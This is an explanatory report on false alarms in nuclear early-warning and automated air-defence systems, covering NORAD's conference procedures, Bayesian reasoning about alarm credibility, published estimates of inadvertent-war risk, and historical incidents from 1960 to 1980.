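# False alarms in automated defence systems and the risk of unintended war

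## What is a false alarm in a defence system, and how could it start a war?

A false alarm in a defence system is a report of an attack or a hostile target when there is none. Satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can raise one, and so can the radar and software of an air-defence battery whose crew has seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy. Armed forces automate this work because people alone could not sift the signals in time. A false alarm could start a war if a state believes it and responds by using force or preparing to use it.

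The opposite error is a missed detection, a real attack that the system fails to report. Designers cannot eliminate both errors at once. Every detector has an alarm threshold, the signal strength at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold means the system misses fewer real attacks, but more harmless events set it off. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated a run of American false alarms, called this balance a continuing problem in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The warning satellites had to detect every launch, but various events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that looks much like a rocket motor's.

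How a warning system balances speed against certainty is a matter of policy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. The rulebook treats the balance as adjustable and states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, it puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because the missiles arrive quickly and the troops need time to react. For an attack on North America, it requires unambiguous warning, although both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites.

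### From the satellite to the president

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and report them to decision-makers. The American system is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how it grew from a line of 57 Arctic radars, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to spot Soviet bombers, to include missile-warning radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s.

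A missile launched from a silo in Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021); one launched from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. Within minutes of liftoff, satellites in high orbit pick up the heat of the burning motor, and a ground station in Colorado turns their data into an event report. The 2011 rulebook divides this work into detection (picking the event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect) and notification (sending the result to the command centres).

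Radar stations in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile itself in mid-flight, relying on a different physical effect from the satellites. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, both kinds of sensor must show an attack before anyone believes it. The radars pick up an intercontinental missile some minutes after the satellites do, and until then the officers on duty have only one kind of evidence.

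The data come together at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 three other command posts also monitored for attack: Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so their duty officers could compare it with the data they received directly. Data from every other sensor reached them only through NORAD's computers.

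The chain ends with the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and decide. Submarine-launched missiles could shorten even that time. They could also destroy many of the ground radars and command posts, so Hart and Goldwater stressed that the whole system would remain available only briefly after the first detection.

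Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before any warhead lands. The ten-minute limit applies only if a president wants to keep this option open. A president doesn't have to launch on warning, as defenders of the current posture point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, because enough American forces would survive a first strike to retaliate later. Whether to keep the option is a long-running dispute, which a later section covers.

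### Three conferences

Between the sensors and the president stood a ladder of telephone conferences. Hart and Goldwater described them as they worked in 1979 and 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What it could do | How many, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Compare the data until NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
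| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Assess the threat and direct first steps to help forces survive | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Put the decision on a response before the president | 0 |

Routine display conferences, the lowest level, averaged nearly seven a day, many of them about harmless heat sources or a change in a sensor's settings. Conferences about a possible threat averaged about two a week. Only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference: a rocket body falling out of orbit, a test scenario fed into the live system, a Soviet training launch and a failed computer chip. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a fifth such conference, on 6 June 1980. However, a White House memorandum from that day, *Another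 False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the incident as stopping short of that level, so four is more likely the correct count.

Strategic Air Command's duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start engines without going through the ladder of conferences. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) explained to President Carter that the bombers no longer flew armed patrols around the clock, so any warning, however improbable, had to raise their readiness or they might be destroyed on the runway. Such precautions could begin before anyone had judged whether the warning was real, and only the use of weapons had to wait for that judgement.

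The names have since changed to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences in the 2011 rulebook. The president would still join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers if the system identified an attack. The Congressional Research Service adds that an "anomalous event" could be enough for him to join.

### What the machines do, and what they get wrong

"Automation" covers several quite different things along this chain and in the air defences outside it.

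The oldest method is the fixed rule. Engineers write down in advance what a missile looks like, and a computer checks each track against the description. The satellites of 1980 worked this way, comparing each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. A fixed rule fails when something harmless fits the description, or when the early data are too limited to identify a threat, as with the training launch of March 1980. A computer can work out only a range of possible landing places from the first part of a missile's path. Operators call this range a threat fan, and in March 1980 it seemed to include part of the United States. A great advantage of a fixed rule is that an engineer can usually find out afterwards why it raised an alarm.

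Some air-defence weapons have an automatic mode in which they detect, classify and shoot at a target without a further human command, because a missile skimming towards a ship may leave no time for one. They make much the same classification errors as any other rule-based system, but no person checks the classification before the weapon fires. Armed forces also value autonomy for times when jamming cuts the link to the operator, according to a 2025 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. With the link cut, the operator could not call the weapon off.

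A machine-learning classifier works out its own description of a threat from a large set of examples, which lets it pick up patterns that no engineer would think to specify. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect such models to combine data from several sensors, tell warheads from decoys and reduce the number of false alarms. But a model can fail without warning when the data it meets differ from the data it learned from (distribution shift), an enemy can feed it signals designed to mislead it (spoofing), and its operators may be unable to tell why it reached a given answer. SIPRI's paper lists this brittleness and opacity among the technical limits that could lead to misidentified threats.

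Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a kind of decision-support system. They summarise intelligence, draft assessments or suggest courses of action rather than watch for attacks. They typically fail by producing a fluent statement that is false or omits a crucial report. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, considered the models of that time too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He worried most that a summary written for a conventional purpose could feed into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning, where the people using it may not know that a machine helped produce it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, would make errors in the summary harder to catch.

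Analysts disagree about how much AI has already entered nuclear command and control. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration was under way. They cite agreements between AI companies and American nuclear laboratories, but this is weak evidence because the agreements concern research and model testing, and have little to do with missile warning. Their better evidence is that the head of Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising the system, for processing data and supporting decisions, while insisting that humans would keep the final say. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "direct" integration.

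### Three routes from an error to a war

Strategists classify escalation, an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, by what the actors intended. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends to widen or intensify the conflict, as when a government that is losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to force a halt to the fighting. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not know that the other side will consider the act an escalation. For example, one state might disable a satellite to blind its enemy's conventional forces, and the enemy, which also relies on that satellite for warning of nuclear attack, might take this as the prelude to a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a missile battery malfunctions and shoots down a neighbour's aircraft.

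False alarms don't fit these categories well. A president who retaliates against missiles that do not exist gives the order deliberately but does not intend to start a war. It is more useful to trace how the error could lead to war, which it can do in three main ways. None of them requires a computer with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so all three remain possible under the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans must keep control of that decision.

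A false alarm could start a war most directly if a state answered it with a strike. The error would have to get past the sensor checks and the conferences and reach a leader who believed it and chose to launch before the supposed warheads landed. Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the United States had come close to this in June 1980, since people at every post recognised the error within minutes. The evidence supports them on those incidents, but it covers only a fault in equipment that passed messages between command posts. Officers recognised that fault largely because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing, as the Department of Defense told Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980). An error that begins in the sensors takes away part of that check, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced such an error in 1983.

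In a second route to war, a crew fires because of a false alarm and the other side takes the shot for a deliberate attack. That side sees only that its aircraft or launcher has been destroyed, and cannot quickly learn that it was an error. The risk of a nuclear response is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Russia's Iskander launchers, which SIPRI uses as an example, fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, so their loss in a mistaken strike could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, missiles arrive much sooner, so the victim has less time to ask what happened.

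In the remaining route, one side takes precautions against a false warning without firing a shot, and the other side sees them and concludes that an attack is coming. In June 1980 the US Pacific Command's airborne command post took off simply because the duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, even though the purpose of the conference was to bring the incident to an orderly close. Each such precaution makes sense on its own, since an aircraft on the ground is easy to destroy. But to an observer who doesn't know about the false alarm, bombers starting their engines could just as well be preparing for a first strike.

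It is harder to establish how often anyone has drawn that conclusion. After the false alarm of November 1979, according to UPI (2019), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger" of the error, which shows that Moscow was alarmed but not that it raised its own readiness. The stronger evidence is from 1983, when senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises, as shown by Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a later report in which an American intelligence board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Exercises fed those fears, and a government can announce an exercise in advance, unlike a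 scramble set off by a false alarm.

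## How much does a single warning of attack prove?

Each of these routes to war begins with people who must judge whether to believe an alarm. To do that, they need to know how good the sensor is and how often real attacks occur, which is called the base rate. Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms will be false, even from a very good sensor.

### Setting the threshold

A warning satellite might score each hot spot by how closely it resembles a rocket motor. Sunlight glinting off cloud would usually score low and a missile high, but the scores vary, so a bright glint would sometimes outscore a faint missile. The alarm threshold lies where the two ranges of scores overlap, so harmless events that score above it set off false alarms, and the system misses missiles that score below it.

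Suppose a warning system gives harmless events an average score of 0 and missiles an average score of 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system raises an alarm for any score above 1.5, halfway between the averages, it raises a false alarm for 7% of harmless events and misses 7% of missiles. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6% of harmless events, but the system then misses 31% of missiles. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts missed missiles to 0.6% but raises false alarms to 31% of harmless events. Reducing both errors requires separating the two curves further, with a better sensor or a better classifier working on the same data. If missiles scored 5 on average, a threshold of 2.5 would keep both error rates at 0.6%.

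A claim that new software cuts false alarms means little without the figure for missed detections, because raising the alarm threshold also cuts false alarms but can make the system miss more real attacks.

A real warning system has several successive thresholds, one for each level of conference. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, gives NORAD's counts for seven years.

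| Year | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The number of lower-level conferences grew sixfold, while the number of higher-level ones fell to zero. Marsh attributes the growth to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The higher-level conferences probably stopped in part because, under a new NORAD practice, the commander would likely halt the process if the sensor site couldn't confirm a threat. She concluded that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony from later the same year, reported that false events had continued. Both can be right, because Marsh counted only errors that led to a threat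 assessment conference.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to a warning system, it reads:

chance that an alarm is real = (D × A) ÷ (D × A + F × (1 − A))

A is the probability of an attack on a given day, D is the probability that the system detects an attack if there is one, and F is the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

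Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in the 547 days from January 1979 to June 1980. If each counts as a false alarm, F, the chance of a false alarm on a given day, is about 0.0073. Nobody has tested the system against a real attack, so we have to assume a value for D, the chance that it would detect one. We use 99% as an illustration. Suppose also that A, the chance of an attack on a given day in peacetime, is 1 in 100,000, or one attack in about 270 years.

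Counting days makes the formula easier to understand. Ten million days like these would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 73,000 false alarms, so only about 0.14% of all alarms would be real. Even though the system detects almost every attack, an officer who assumed that every alarm was false would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

Suppose the same alarm goes off during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a day. Ten thousand such days would include 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 72 false alarms, so about 58% of alarms would be real. With the same sensor, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 135 (D divided by F) in both cases, but the odds before the alarm are much higher in the crisis.

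Lower-level conferences are much weaker evidence of an attack. Conferences about a possible threat took place roughly every four days, so on the same assumptions, the chance that one held in peacetime concerned a real attack would be about 1 in 27,000. Routine conferences would take place whether or not an attack was under way, so holding one is no evidence either way.

The figure of 0.0073 is uncertain. One of the four conferences concerned a real launch, and the duty officer called another only to close an incident that every command post already knew was an error. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.019 a day. False alarms also come in clusters. The Department of Defense told Carter of three false warnings that occurred within two weeks, all from the same component. The first lasted six seconds and prompted no action, so it doesn't appear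 in a count of threat assessment conferences. Before that June, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD kept no records of errors in its computers and communications, though its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. Even at the lowest plausible rate, however, only about 1 in 200 peacetime alarms would be real, so a single alarm would still not be convincing.

The attack probability matters much more, and nobody can measure it. NORAD had a rule of thumb for taking it into account. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what the United States knew about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a "high confidence" assessment.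 In a crisis, intelligence could already be positive, so a single false alarm from the satellites or radars could be enough to reach "high confidence".

NORAD was right to treat tension as evidence. In the example above, moving from peacetime to a crisis raises the odds of an attack about a thousandfold, which is more than the alarm does. But the crisis and the alarm together raise the probability of an attack to only 58%, and a president who heard "high confidence" would be unlikely to think there was a 42% chance of no missiles. Blair also found that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it, so an ordinary breakdown could have been mistaken for evidence of an attack.

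A low probability of attack doesn't mean officers should ignore an alarm. A 0.14% chance may well justify starting the bombers' engines, but it comes nowhere near justifying a launch.

### When a second sensor agrees

Confirmation from a second sensor multiplies the odds of a real attack again. The multiplier is the share of real attacks the second sensor would confirm, divided by the share of the first sensor's false alarms it would confirm. Suppose it confirms 99% of real attacks. If it is independent of the first sensor and confirms 1% of false alarms, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 99. But if the two sensors share a fault that makes the second confirm half of the first's false alarms, its confirmation only roughly doubles the odds.

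| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, peacetime | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.14% | 58% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 12% | 99% |
| A second sensor with a shared fault agrees | 0.3% | 73% |

The number of sensors that agree is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Two satellites that look at the same sunlit clouds, or two radars that report through the same faulty computer, may provide little more evidence than one. Operators usually can't tell from the display whether a second warning is independent or comes from the same fault. Even when the rule of dual phenomenology works as intended and two independent sensors both report an attack, on these numbers they are still wrong seven times out of eight in peacetime.

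An independent sensor is also useful when it detects nothing, since that would cut the crisis figure from 58% to about 1.4%. In November 1979, test data in NORAD's computers imitated a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, there was some scepticism from the beginning because tension was low, and the radar sites reported no missiles. The low base rate and the lack of radar detections both suggested that the alarm was false.

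A sensor's failure to detect a missile, though, is evidence against an attack only once the sensor has had time to detect one. Marsh calculated that confirmation from a second kind of sensor would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after a launch. A missile from a submarine off the American coast might land after 12 minutes, and carrying out an order to fire back would take at least 3. A president who insists on confirmation from both sensors would therefore have between zero and about three minutes to decide.

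### Estimates of the yearly risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war due to false alarms. They multiply the rate of false alarms by the chance that officers fail to resolve one in time, and some also multiply by the chance that a leader then launches.

Marsh compared two policies for the United States: firing on the evidence of a single kind of sensor, and waiting for evidence from two. She took a rate of one serious false alarm a year from NORAD's counts. If the president answered each one with a strike, the first policy would lead to an accidental war after about a year on average. She offers this as a lower bound, since a false alarm would also have to last long enough to convince him. Under the second policy, two false alarms on different sensors would have to overlap for at least three minutes, which she calculated would take 19,467 years or more.

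That reassuring figure depends on her assumption that the sensors fail independently. If just 1 false alarm in 100 had a cause that set off both kinds of sensor, then at one false alarm a year the average wait would fall to about a century. Nobody knows what proportion of false alarms have such a cause, so the thesis shows that waiting for a second sensor helps, but not how much.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a much grimmer conclusion about crises. They modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and found almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the superpowers were ready to launch on warning. They thought both sides believed a serious crisis would force them into that posture. Using NORAD's data, they calculated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.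 The figure applies only if there is such a crisis and both sides adopt that posture, and it doesn't account for what leaders would do, so it is not the chance of war, although it is sometimes mistaken for that. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on similar grounds, because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and made retaliation automatic once an alarm had stayed unresolved past the point at which the missiles would be lost.

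Barrett and colleagues supplied the missing steps with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. A launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm is at the top, and the events that would have to coincide are below it. The model multiplies probabilities where several conditions must all hold and adds rates where any one of several events is enough. It assumes that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The researchers gave each uncertain input a range and ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new values from those ranges each time.

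They used the same yearly counts as Marsh for conferences on possible threats and threat assessments. They put the chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia at 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2%, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days, and that during it a possible-threat alarm that nobody resolved in time could reach the president even without a second sensor.

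Under that assumption, the share of alarms left unresolved depends heavily on how much time is available. At the middle of each range, officers take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. The United States would have about 20 minutes to decide on a response to land-based missiles and about 3 minutes for submarine-launched missiles, if it were willing to act on a warning from one kind of sensor. The model then leaves 0.3% of alarms unresolved in the first case and 40% in the second. The result is also very sensitive to the average resolution time, which could be anywhere from 1 to 6 minutes. For land-based missiles, the unresolved share is less than one in a hundred million at 1 minute and about 1 in 29 at 6 minutes.

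The model gives an average probability of inadvertent nuclear war of 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. A constant risk of 0.9% a year would mean about a 36% chance of such a war over half a century. However, the model's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7% a year, a 350-fold difference.

Much of this spread comes from guesses, the most important of which is the probability that a leader would launch after a false alarm had passed every other check. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) explains how they chose it. For quiet times they had one case, in 1995, when Russia's leadership considered a response to a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch. They had no cases from a crisis, so there they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which amounts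 to assuming that a leader would launch half the time on average. No evidence about any leader supports that figure, which is what the method produces when there are no data.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They treated the Russian system as equivalent to the American one, and their false-alarm rates were 30 years old because NORAD had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. They thought their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high, but they left out many ways the system could fail. Better records may never turn up. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that documentary evidence about nuclear accidents is virtually nonexistent and that most of what people know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

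The historical record doesn't narrow the estimate much either. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war were grounds for rejecting an average risk above 8% a year, but conceded that many readers would find this test too weak. At a risk of 7% a year, there would still be about a 7% chance of going 37 years without such a war. They also noted that their median was close to an earlier estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. But they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from Hellman, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

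Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends the approach on other grounds. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight already use it for disasters that have not yet happened, and it can reveal paths to nuclear use that people might otherwise overlook. He accepts that applying it to nuclear deterrence is difficult and needs much more research. The models are probably more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war, because a bad guess about how leaders would act affects the estimates for both policies in much the same way. For instance, Barrett and colleagues estimate that the median risk would fall by about two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. That estimate depends much less than the 0.9% figure on how often a leader would launch.

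### What fewer false alarms would change

Saltini and colleagues expect machine learning to reduce false alarms. If a classifier cut the false alarm rate in the Bayes example tenfold without missing any more attacks, four false alarms in 18 months would become about four in 15 years, and officers would have far fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. But almost 99% of peacetime alarms would still be false. In the crisis example, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 58% to about 93%.

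A tenfold cut would be hard to achieve with a classifier alone. Of the four events behind the 1979–80 figure, only the rocket body and the Soviet training launch came from what sensors had detected. The other two arose inside the computers and communications, so software that reads sensor signals would not have prevented them. Perfect classification would have halved the false-alarm rate, raising the peacetime figure from 0.14% to 0.27%. A better classifier also would not change the base rate, or make two sensors independent if both relied on the same model.

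In Barrett and colleagues' model, too, cutting false alarms reduces the risk by less than one might expect, but the reason is statistical. No American false alarm has ever reached a missile attack conference, so the model uses the number of past alarms that stopped short of one to estimate the chance that the next will reach it. After 60 harmless threat assessments, the formula gives an average chance of 1 in 62. After only 30, it gives 1 in 32. Halving the number of alarms therefore almost doubles the estimated chance that each will go further, which leaves that part of the risk nearly unchanged. This result reflects how little anyone can learn from a short record and is not a finding about how officers behave.

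The officers' behaviour could have a similar effect. Some extra trust in a rarer alarm is justified, since by Bayes' rule an alarm from a system with a tenth of the false alarms is ten times stronger evidence. But trust could grow faster than that. If false alarms become ten times rarer and officers become twenty times as likely to believe each one, they will act on twice as many false alarms a year, even though the machine has improved. A crew that sees one serious alarm in several years would also get little practice at doubting one, whereas NORAD's officers in 1980 dealt with some kind of indication several times a day.

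Officers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may be slow to recognise a real attack. After the error of November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. None of these models measured how far operators' trust follows a machine's record, which experiments would have to test.

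## How were past false warnings of nuclear attack caused and caught?

The best-known false alarms had quite different causes, although estimates of the yearly risk treat them as interchangeable. In four of the six cases below, a radar or satellite detected something real that looked like a missile, such as the moon or sunlight on clouds. In the other two, the sensors worked correctly and the false warning arose in NORAD's own computers. The American cases are much better documented, because officials wrote memos about them within days and archives have since released many of these. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rest largely on what participants said years later.

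### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack coming over the horizon. The station was the first of its kind and had just begun operating.

The radar had picked up "echoes from the moon", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a briefing on American false warnings. A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return. An echo from 4,000 kilometres away returns in less than three-hundredths of a second, so a radar built for that range can send dozens of pulses a second and match each echo to the latest pulse. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar matches it to the latest pulse, the moon seems to be a few thousand kilometres away, within the range where a missile would appear.

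The Archive mentions no movement of forces and says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. According to a widely repeated account, NORAD's deputy commander asked where Khrushchev was and concluded from the answer that an attack made no sense.

### Mount Hebo, October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski about the call later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted impact point was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

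The radar was at Mount Hebo, in Oregon. Hart and Goldwater explained a year later that it had tracked a rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and had generated a false launch report. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had reported no evidence of a malfunction and said that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable". The software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles, and he thought the cause might remain unknown indefinitely. Hart and Goldwater may have had the results of later analysis, but they didn't explain how the cause was established.

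Odom did not describe any movement of forces. The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called a higher-level conference, which would have included Brzezinski, Defence Secretary Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The alarm was over within minutes. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to listen to NORAD and wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. He added that he could have connected the president at once, but the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

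The phrase "high confidence" probably made the call more frightening than it should have been. NORAD gave separate ratings for whether its equipment was working properly and whether an attack was under way, and a listener who hears only that confidence in the system is high can easily think a missile is coming. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, which Odom noted was accurate because the radar was correctly tracking a piece of falling space debris.

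### NORAD, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400, and according to Brown, more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines.

The warning came from a simulated attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software with a third-world-war scenario on an off-line backup system, and the test generated hundreds of artificial launch messages. Some of this data reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened. NORAD had earlier asked for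 a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds.

Ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post took off. The command post is the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board. Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account deserves more weight because it is much closer to the event and was secret when he wrote it, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

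According to Brown's report, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could tell within a minute, from data they received directly, that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles on the screens. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to formally assess that no attack was under way.

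### NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's own screens never showed an attack.

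Hart and Goldwater traced the error to a routine check on NORAD's communications. To prove that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200, at random in different parts of the message and for different command posts. The circuit was in the equipment that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages, so the analysis itself was correct. But NORAD's officers could not see the false numbers, because they had no display of what NORAD was sending.

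Investigators never fully explained why the circuit failed. Several laboratories and contractors examined tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as the cause. NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again on the afternoon of 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that later tests could not make the circuit fail.

On 3 June, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the president's command aircraft, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, taxied into position for take-off, but the senior watch officer at the Pentagon held it there because the threat had vanished from his screens. Its counterpart in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. On 6 June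 some crews started their engines again, but the president's command aircraft did not move.

The officers were convinced within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were receiving different figures. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a memo to the secretary of state, put the length of each alarm at about three minutes. Clearing up took longer, according to the NORAD chronology in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). On 3 June, false figures kept appearing for at least a quarter of an hour, and the last conference closed about half an hour after the first alarm.

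### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off and to call back with confirmation. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

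The National Security Archive's 2012 briefing dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer fits that incident. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives the same date. Kimball (2019), in an article with much the same wording, dates the call to 3 June 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser also gives the 1980 date in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), and writes that the first report was of 220 missiles from submarines.

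The call in Brzezinski's story more likely came during the June alarm than the November one. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits a call at about three. UPI puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. too, but Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the incident closely, puts it at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was almost 11 a.m. in Washington. The circuit fault in June changed zeros to 2s and could easily have produced the figures 220 or 2,200, whereas the November display showed about 1,400 missiles. Odom also listened to the conference on 3 June, and described it as "eerie" in a note quoted by the National Security Archive. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story many years later, and either man could have merged the two alarms, which were seven months apart.

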